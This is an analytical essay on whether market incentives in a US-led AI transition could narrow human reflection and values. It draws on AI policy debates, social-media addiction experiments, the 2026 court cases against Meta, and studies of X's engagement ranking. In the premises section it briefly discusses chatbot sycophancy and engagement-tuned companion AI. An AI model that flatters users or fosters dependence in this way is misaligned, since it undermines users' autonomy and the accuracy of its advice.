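# Market incentives in a US-led AI transition as a threat to human reflection and autonomy

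## The argument that commercial AI could narrow human values without repression

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how much it matters which of them leads. They disagree most sharply about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The transition to transformative AI is called US-led or China-led depending on which country's companies and government hold the decisive lead during it. The United States has a short lead for now. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated that the leading US laboratories were six to nine months ahead and that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity.

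Most of the public argument over who should lead in AI is about power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) would gain irreversible dominance. Another argument, based on values, is that a freer society should lead because it is more likely to keep questioning and improving its moral views.

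One objection to the argument from values accepts all its claims about Chinese repression. American companies earn money from attention and habit. Even without censorship or policing, AI systems that they tune for attention and habit could narrow people's values and weaken their ability to examine them. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, complain that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. One of those questions is surely how the winner's products would affect the people who use them.

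### The case for an American lead

Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance, made the argument from values in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), an essay posted under the name OscarD. Delaney concedes more than most supporters of an American lead would. In Delaney's view, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might make the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) so secure that it could police speech less, because protest would no longer threaten it. Superintelligence might also let a planned economy avoid blunders on the scale of the Great Leap Forward. Delaney tentatively expects the average person in such a future to live fairly well, but acknowledges that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control.

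That future would lack reflection, which means examining one's own beliefs and values and revising them for reasons one can endorse. Lifelong meat-eaters reflect when they read about factory farms, argue the matter out with a friend, and then change their diet or decide, with better reasons than before, not to. Societies also reflect, more slowly, through books, courts and elections. Delaney points to the growth of moral concern in recent centuries for peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and argues that the best possible futures may need further changes of that size. A society that lets many views compete has a better chance of finding moral truths, if they exist, because they probably differ greatly from any current ideology. Even if there are none, a pluralistic process may still lead to an outcome that most people would prefer. A state that concentrates power in a few party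 leaders would not make this kind of progress. Its subjects might be comfortable, but the future would still lack most of the value it could have had.

Delaney offers little evidence, and partly admits this. Delaney calls the claim that most moral innovation began in the West an "impression", and told a commenter that a related claim about the strength of Western philosophy was "vibes-based". Taiwan is the essay's best evidence. It shares much of China's heritage but has democratic institutions and, by Delaney's account, does much better than China on liberalism and pluralism, which suggests that institutions matter more than culture. But Taiwan's example cannot show that liberal institutions are sufficient, and Delaney does not consider how a liberal society's commercial products might affect the habit of reflection.

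Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, proposes policies to secure a US lead in AI. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten export controls on advanced chips, stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on outputs harvested from American models, and promote American AI abroad. The aim is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper is mainly concerned with repression and security. Authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, and powerful AI may remove that need.

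The paper barely discusses moral progress, but it does claim that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American AI is the backbone of the world economy and democratic values shape the leading systems. Anthropic has an interest in this outcome because it sells the kind of product whose export it recommends. The reasoning also has a gap. Companies, rather than elected governments, design chatbots, and they do so under pressure from customers and investors. A democratic constitution does not determine what those companies train their systems to do.

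### Doubts about the American path

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied beneath Delaney's essay two days after it appeared. Delaney had noted that the moral outlooks he favours, such as concern for all sentient beings, are more common in the West. Wei Dai answered that the outlooks Delaney would most abhor are also more common there, and proportionately even more so. A free society preserves bad values along with good ones, and Wei Dai's example was the belief that some behaviour, or even some thoughts, deserve eternal punishment.

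That example has not held up very well. In February 2026 David Althaus reported in the same thread on a survey with over 1,000 respondents after filtering. Some 16 to 19 per cent of the Chinese respondents consistently endorsed statements in favour of eternal extreme punishment, against 10 to 14 per cent of the Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully, but a co-author of the survey replied that the result held with or without the attention checks. An online poll is weak evidence, but this one counts somewhat against Wei Dai's version of the point.

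Wei Dai's other, more important argument is that Western government may not outlast the arrival of very capable AI, wherever that AI comes from. Subcultures might break away into self-sufficient, AI-powered enclaves with their own rules. Within the economy, Wei Dai expects copies of one central AI, or systems that share its values, to replace today's many separate market decision-makers, because that is the most efficient way to avoid conflicts of interest. Pluralism would then disappear without any ideology driving the change. Wei Dai ended up "pretty torn", perhaps slightly preferring a future under the CCP, and thought both paths incredibly risky.

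Another commenter, titotal, objected that Delaney treated the party's present outlook as permanent, although the worldview of China's leaders had changed massively several times in a century. Delaney replied that superintelligence could put an end to such changes. This is called value lock-in, an event after which powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt values outside a much narrower set than was possible before. A founder does something similar on a small scale by leaving a fortune to a school under a deed that no later trustee can amend. How a whole society's values could become permanent is a separate and harder question. A lock-in would preserve whatever values prevailed at the time, including any that people had picked up from a feed or a chatbot.

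Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to compete harder with China. Yet Drexel's *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) contains the most direct statement that American AI may in practice erode American values more than it supports them. Drexel cites deepfakes that corrupt public discussion, political messages aimed at narrow groups of voters, and algorithms that amplify extreme content, but offers no measurements for any of these and says only that US developers are "arguably" weakening democracy. Drexel is a well-placed observer, but the claim needs testing.

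Drexel also disputes the assumption that a country's technology carries its values abroad. American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, but the Chinese state, with help from American companies, turned it into a tool for surveillance and censorship. If technology does not automatically spread values, there is a weaker basis for both Anthropic's hopes for American exports and the fear that those exports would spread American consumer culture everywhere.

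### The commercial objection in four premises

Laid out in steps, so that evidence can count for or against each one, the objection runs as follows.

1. Firms that offer AI products profit when people use those products more, or come to depend on them.
2. Systems that firms optimize for use or dependence change what people believe and want.
3. The change bypasses people's reflection, or weakens their capacity for it.
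4. A US lead would spread these systems and make their effects last.

If all four hold, a US-led transition could narrow human values without political repression. This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers above makes all of it. Neither Delaney nor Wei Dai discusses advertising or time spent on apps. Drexel comes close to saying that commercial systems change beliefs, but is concerned with the health of democracy and treats the profit motive as secondary. Anthropic says that a lead spreads norms, but presents this as a benefit. Delaney suggests that superintelligence could fix values in place, but applies the idea to governments.

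The claim about profit depends on engagement, the measurable use of a product, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. If someone opens a video app to look up a recipe and is still watching forty minutes later, all forty minutes count as engagement. Engagement optimization means designing or training a system to raise such numbers, whether or not users endorse the result. A firm's incentive to do this depends on how it charges. Advertising revenue tends to rise with every extra minute of use. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each reply, so idle chatter costs it money, and it needs customers who feel unable to cancel. The premise therefore mentions dependence as well as use.

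Several kinds of product could plausibly change what people believe and want. A recommender system, which chooses and orders what each user sees, might do so by showing some things and burying others. A chatbot might do so through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Companion AI, a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship rather than a task, might do so if users come to confide in it.

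The natural defence of these systems is that they give people what they already want. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want on consideration, and revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. Suppose a man says on Sunday that he means to be asleep by eleven, and on Monday scrolls until one. The app has served him well if the scrolling shows what he really wants, but if his considered judgement has the better claim, the app has made money by working against it. Neither answer is right for every case, since people also tell interviewers virtuous things they do not mean. Even where the app has worked against him, his values may be intact, because he still thinks he should sleep. They would narrow only if something further happened, such as his no longer minding that he stays up late.

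The last premise is the easiest to challenge. Drexel doubts that either country can hold a commanding lead for long, because Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The argument also requires that the harm depend on which country leads. If Chinese companies pursue engagement just as hard, the objection is to a business model and gives no reason to prefer either country.

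Defenders of a US lead also argue, in replies to the forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, that the United States has voters, courts, a free press and many nonprofits, and that its politics can change direction every few years. The replies concern the misuse of AI in general, but the argument also applies to commercial products, because a free society can notice that a product is harming people and do something about it. This is probably the defenders' strongest answer, but it relies on voters and journalists to notice the harm, and they use the same products.

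### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Whether a change in someone's views bypasses reflection depends on how it came about. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuasion offers people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion constrains their options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. The target of either usually knows what is going on, whereas manipulation is covert. It intentionally influences people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

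An advertisement on a health website that lists a doctor's contact details simply provides information. Susser and colleagues would call the advertisement manipulative if it were for a psychiatrist and shown only to people whom the advertiser suspected of depression, at the hours when they were likely to feel worst. They are less sure whether Uber manipulated drivers by reminding those who tried to leave its app how close they were to an earnings goal, since many drivers probably understood the trick.

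On this account, manipulation matters because it damages autonomy, which means acting on values and judgements that are one's own, with a real ability to do otherwise. A woman who takes up running because she has decided to get fit, and who could stop tomorrow, acts autonomously. If she now runs on an injured ankle because an app's count of unbroken days has made missing a day unbearable, she has lost some of that autonomy. Susser and colleagues divide autonomy into competency, the ability to think through choices and act on them, and authenticity, which requires that people would endorse their motives if they reflected on them, though they need not examine themselves constantly. They hold that manipulating someone for their own good still does some harm, because it damages the process of deciding even when the outcome is good.

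Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that people can be manipulated and remain autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that prompts its users to question social expectations and choose their own goals. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and on reflection she endorses these changes. She meets the usual tests of autonomy, yet the app's influence on her seems illegitimate. The example is not decisive, since Cordula knows what the app is for and its influence may not be hidden in the sense that Susser and colleagues require. Still, anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to show it with evidence about users, because calling the technology manipulative is not enough.

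The definition is too narrow for the commercial objection in that it requires intent. A recommender system trained on billions of clicks can end up showing anxious people alarming posts because those posts keep them scrolling, even if no engineer planned to exploit anxiety. Influence can also weaken reflection without being hidden. Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters but still takes every hard decision to it may get out of practice at thinking such decisions through.

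### Orwell's prison and Huxley's amusements

The worry that comfort could control people as tyranny does is much older than AI. Its best-known modern statement is *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), a book about American television by the media scholar Neil Postman. Postman contrasted George Orwell's *1984*, where rulers control people through pain, with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where they use pleasure. Orwell feared people who would ban books, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. Postman thought that Huxley had described America. In the closing chapter, *The Huxleyan Warning*, he added that a prison is much easier to recognize and resist than constant amusement, because free societies have long practice in resisting jailers and hardly any in resisting entertainment.

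The contrast is only a starting point for thinking about AI. Postman wrote about broadcasting, which showed everyone the same programme, whereas the systems that Susser and colleagues describe adjust themselves to each user. Distraction is also only one of the possible harms. When a chatbot helps with a serious matter, such as a tax return or a divorce, the danger is misplaced trust.

Postman blamed the medium of television rather than profit. He argued that newscasters adapt to the medium, and that good television favours pictures over argument. If the same is true of chatbots, a company that gave up advertising would still affect its users in much the same way. The commercial objection predicts instead that the effect should change with the incentive.

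The two novels also do not correspond neatly to two countries. Postman himself remarked that tyrants have always known that they could pacify discontent with amusements. China today does a version of this alongside ideological control, which uses law and pressure to decide which political and moral views people may express. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied the posts that Chinese officials write under false names, in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). According to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, which describes the team's work on a large set of leaked emails, the writers were mostly government employees posting in their own time, and their purpose was to distract other users. Many observers had assumed that they were there to argue the government's side.

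## Instagram, TikTok and YouTube: use that people say they do not want

Chinese officials post distractions to protect the party, whereas Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, hold people's attention because advertisers pay for it. Economists have run large experiments on social media and juries have heard weeks of testimony about it, so it offers better evidence on the commercial objection than any newer AI product. It is also a fair test of that objection because people use these apps free of charge and under no threat. Most of this use is probably because people like the apps, but economists have also found in their experiments a good deal of use that people would rather cut out.

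### How a feed can gain time and lose value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. That could be right, but the guest might also be hoping that the host will move the bowl away. Companies that run feeds are usually in the host's position, because they have to infer what users want from clicks and viewing time.

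In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen, and if that post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If the post doesn't appeal to it, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time that the impulsive self will probably waste. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, but someone who feels guilty about harmless fun might do better to ignore the reflective self now and then.

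Four numbers determine how a visit goes. An average post is worth *v* to the reflective self for as long as that self stays interested, and the same moment spent on something else would be worth *W*. After each post, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*. Each post hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, a quality that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

The part of the visit that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and each post brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user goes on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, gaining nothing and losing *W* each time. So:

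Posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that a post is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1. Three feeds then compare as follows.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

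A company that compared the plain and moreish feeds by counting posts viewed would choose the moreish one, which gets almost twice as many views but gives users a tenth of the value. Visits to the more interesting feed last about as long as visits to the moreish one and are worth twenty times as much. The company therefore cannot tell from the length of visits alone whether it has improved its product or made it harder to put down.

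If the company raises *p* further, to 0.92, the net value falls to minus 1.5 and the user stops opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quit, roughly as happens when a heavy user announces that they are deleting their account. But some moreishness can be good for people, because gripping posts are often enjoyable too. If *v* in the plain feed rose from 2 to 2 + *p*, the user would do best with *p* at about 0.68, where a visit would be worth almost 15. The company would get the longest visits with *p* at about 0.95, where a visit would be worth nothing to the user.

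Kleinberg and colleagues reach this result even though they assume a company that wants only to make its users happy. The company goes wrong because it treats what users do as a guide to what they want. This complicates the argument that commercial incentives are to blame, since a non-profit feed that ranked posts by viewing time would have the same fault. The profit motive matters mainly because a company that sells advertising has little reason to look for a better measure.

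The model also assumes that a user's reflective self foresees the wasted time and stays away whenever a visit would do more harm than good. Under this assumption, the app can never leave anyone worse off than if it did not exist. Experiments with real users give reasons to doubt that conclusion.

### Paying people to cut down, and letting them set limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment designed to measure how much more people use their phones than they want to. It covered roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. An app on the participants' phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok.

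The economists offered some participants roughly $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over about three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Using the apps evidently makes people more likely to use them later.

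Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their future use and were not paid to use it. The tool cut average use by 22 minutes a day, although a person whose two selves agree would have no reason to restrict tomorrow's scrolling. Participants were also partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits build up, so the reflective self in the model forecasts better than most people do.

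Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If that average applied to someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps, perfect self-control would reduce their use by about 45 minutes a day. Their June 2026 policy brief revisits the experiment, and a summary of the brief attributes about one-third of social media use to "digital addiction". They use the term to mean habit combined with poor self-control, which falls far short of a medical diagnosis.

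The 22 minutes are firmer evidence than the 31 per cent because they come from a randomized comparison, while the percentage depends on how the economists modelled temptation. The study also took place during the pandemic, when many people had little else to do. Still, the limit-setting result is hard to explain if behaviour simply reveals what people want. It also implies that self-control problems do not account for most of the time people spend on these apps.

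### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

A student with perfect self-control might still keep Instagram because friends make plans there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to separate the pleasure of using an app from the disadvantage of being the only one without it. Their experiments gave college students a reason to answer honestly, because the answers could have real financial consequences.

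In a 2023 study, Bursztyn and colleagues asked students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept using theirs. The average was about $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which on its own would suggest that both apps make students considerably better off. But when the researchers asked about a deactivation that also covered the other students, students would on average pay about $28 for everyone, themselves included, to be off TikTok, and about $10 for everyone to be off Instagram.

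The first set of figures is high partly because it includes compensation for being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to luxury brands, which people may buy to avoid the low status of not owning them. They call the result a product market trap, in which active users of a product would prefer that it did not exist. No company can sell these students what they want, because that would require their classmates to leave the platform too.

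The averages do not mean that every student would welcome a shutdown. Four weeks is also a short time, and college students probably depend more on a shared social scene than most adults do. Even so, this finding damages the revealed-preference defence more than the one about self-control does. People can think calmly, act on their best judgement, and still end up in a situation most of them would not have chosen. The problem also extends beyond American companies, since the Chinese company ByteDance created TikTok, which did worse than Instagram on this measure.

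### The case that the harm is small

The evidence that social media makes people unhappy is weaker than the public debate suggests, and none of the findings above show that it does. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, and that its negative association with well-being was only slightly stronger than that of regularly eating potatoes.

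Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that the analysis should have looked at different types of media, and at girls and boys, separately. Television and social media may have different effects, and the association between social media and poor mental health is stronger among girls. Heavy and light users can also differ substantially even when use explains only a small share of the variation in mental health. Surveys like these cannot settle the dispute, because unhappiness may be what leads teenagers to spend more time online.

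Studies that better identify cause and effect point to a modest harm. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being, about 0.09 standard deviations. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in its early years and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. The average effect on well-being is probably small and negative, with larger effects on some young people.

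Defenders of these services can also point to the value users place on them. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) found that the median Facebook user in its 2016 sample would need about $48 to give it up for a month. Temptation is a poor explanation of that figure, because people make such a choice in a calm moment. A better reply, drawn from the experiments with students, is that the payment someone needs to quit alone also compensates them for being left out. That reply works for Facebook but much less well for an instructional video on YouTube, which is just as useful if nobody else watches it.

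Small effects on happiness limit how alarming the evidence of unwanted use can be, but they do not refute it, because people can be just as happy and still wish they had spent their time differently.

### What the juries decided in 2026

In 2026, American courts considered whether companies must pay for harm to children from products that are hard to put down. The plaintiff in a Los Angeles case was a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram when she was young, and that this had contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts.

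On 25 March the jury found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in foreseeable ways, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). The jury reached the same findings about YouTube. Ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two with the companies, Good Morning America reported. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

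The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The outcome of the appeals may depend largely on Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. K.G.M.'s lawyers tried to avoid it by focusing on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click.

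The verdict is narrower than the phrase "social media addiction trial" implies, because it concerned one person who had started using the apps as a child. The jurors did not have to decide whether Instagram harms the average teenager, or consider whether adults who overuse it have lost control of their lives.

A New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta in March. It found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. But that case was partly about other matters, including whether Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

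New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) then considered, without a jury, the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. One reason, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), was that Meta's competitors use the same features, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. News From The States reported that the judge also cited Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal.

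The largest case ended in August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The sum is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. According to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026), the main terms include a hard cap on children's daily use and no push notifications during school hours. Before the settlement, a former Meta engineering director, Arturo Béjar, testified that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of users' mental well-being. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in the autumn, when Meta and then Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with the plaintiffs.

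These cases give some support to the view that a free society will correct harmful products. Journalists reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls, and five years later the company was accepting limits on its business. But those limits protect children and do nothing for an adult who wants a less habit-forming feed. Even for children, the New Mexico court did not change how posts are ranked.

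### Weakness of will or loss of self-government

People ate too much and went to bed too late long before Instagram or TikTok existed. If overuse of social media is the same sort of failing, it is a nuisance and hardly a threat to human values. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) draws a helpful distinction. It describes one drug addict who hates the craving and wishes not to give in to it, and another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, who has the craving and does not care whether they give in. Of the two, only the wanton has stopped judging their own desires.

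By this standard, most adults who overuse social media have kept the most important part of self-government. Participants who set limits on their own phones had examined a habit and disapproved of it. People were also able to cut back. A payment of $2.50 an hour led them to give up more than a third of their use, and few people with a serious addiction would do that for so little money. In Susser and colleagues' terms, the apps weaken competency, the ability to act on one's judgement, but leave authenticity largely intact.

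Overuse of these apps differs from ordinary weakness of will because a company is working to strengthen the temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that a party host would have to bioengineer the chips to match what a company can do with an enormous supply of content and constant measurement. People can usually learn to manage an ordinary temptation because it stays the same from year to year. A feed changes whenever the company finds a version that holds people longer, and its users tend not to notice the habit forming. For most adults, though, overuse is still much closer to ordinary weakness of will than to a loss of self-government.

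The students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok have a different problem. They may have the willpower to quit, but none of them alone can make the campus free of it. Only a collective decision, such as a school rule or a law, could do that. They know what they would prefer, so in their case too the market has kept people from getting what they prefer on reflection, but has not changed that preference.

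The commercial objection holds that products change what people believe and want. The evidence on overuse shows only a change in how people spend their evenings, and whether feeds also alter political opinions is a separate question. The objection is most plausible for children. A woman who first had Instagram at nine has no earlier idea of a normal evening, so she may never mind the scrolling. Neither experiment could have detected this, since one studied adults and the other college students.

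## X's feed: ranking by engagement and its effect on opinion

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. X is the best place to study how a feed affects political opinion, because its users discuss politics a great deal, the company has published parts of its ranking code, and in 2023 users could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, "For you", was the default and ranked posts by expected engagement. When researchers moved people from the chronological feed to "For you", those people's opinions shifted by a few percentage points on some political questions. It is less clear whether the pursuit of engagement caused the shift.

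### How the feed ranks posts

Each time a user opens the app, the software picks a few dozen posts from millions of recent ones. It does this in four steps.

1. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers.
2. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on.
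3. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has set for that action, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by score, after some adjustments, and removes any that break the rules.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code that X released in August 2026, reports that the current model makes about sixty predictions for every post and that 35 posts end up in the feed. The system also lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, so that a single prolific account cannot fill the screen.

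The third step is the most important, and in 2023 Twitter published the weights it used there. Suppose the software is choosing between two posts for Maya, who strongly supports one political party. One is a friend's photo of a loaf of bread, and the other is a stranger's insult to her party. The chances below are invented. The weights are those that Social Media Today, a trade publication, listed in 2023, and X has since replaced them.

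| Action | 2023 weight | Bread: chance | Bread: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 8% | 1.080 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Total | | | 0.405 | | 1.855 |

The insulting post scores more than four times as high as the post about bread, although Maya is much more likely to like the one about bread. The high weight on replies would produce this result even if nobody at Twitter wanted insults in her feed, because people often reply to things that annoy them.

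The example leaves out several actions, including negative ones such as tapping "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that the 2023 formula gave negative feedback a high weight, and thought this was good for users because they could steer the feed away from posts they didn't want. If the model had predicted that Maya would tap "not interested" on the insulting post, that post could have ranked below the one about bread.

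### What X has disclosed since 2023

X released newer code in January 2026 but withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could use the release to audit the system.

In August X published the weights again. Social Media Today reported that a like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, while a reply had fallen to about 5 and copying a post's link earned about 20. The penalties were 43 points for "not interested", 59 for a mute and 234 for a report. The weights apply to predictions about a single viewer, not to what other people have done, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If we count only likes, reposts and replies, Maya's insult would now score 0.425 and the bread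 0.17. A one per cent chance that she would tap "not interested" would cancel the insult's whole score.

X has kept changing its ranking formula. In October Musk announced two changes that Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. In December Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X had started to check for posts that fish for replies. X says predicted replies do not raise the ranking of such posts, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force. X has apparently recognized that replying to a post is a poor sign that someone wants to see more like it.

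Publishing the weights reveals only part of how X ranks posts. The weights are applied to predictions from what X calls a Grok-based model, named after Musk's chatbot, which learns from users' behaviour. If a user argued with strangers all last week, the model will predict that they'll do it again, and the published weights wouldn't show that. To find out how the feed affects people, researchers have to study its users.

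### Angry posts that users valued less

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes an audit of the feed with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

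People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system, so the chronological feed served as a baseline for what users had chosen to see. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than that baseline by 0.47 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference by the usual conventions of social science. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. After reading them, users felt somewhat worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

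Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. It therefore succeeded by the company's measure even though users preferred the chronological feed's political tweets, much as a feed can succeed by that measure when people scroll for longer than they mean to.

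One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-sorting each participant's roughly twenty tweets by the participant's own ratings. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference may therefore be a poor way to encourage reflection, because it could leave people with fewer opposing views to consider.

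This result is tentative, because Milli and colleagues had few tweets to choose from and the algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite posts from opponents if more had been available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced the hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their two feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For you" feed than posts that matched them (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The researchers pointed to replies as a cause, writing in Fast Company Middle East that the algorithm learns most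 strongly from replies and that people often reply to object. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, because Democrats objected more to the posts they answered.

Some of the same researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values its user claims to hold. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that users could set such controls to get the feeds they wanted, and that these feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein warns that a tool like this could end up echoing people's tastes, as Milli's results would also suggest.

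### Seven weeks on a different feed

People can feel worse about the other party just after reading a tweet without changing their politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested for a more lasting effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. They ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

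About three-quarters of the participants had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. In each, they compared people who switched with people who started on the same feed and kept it. The table gives each effect in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
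|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

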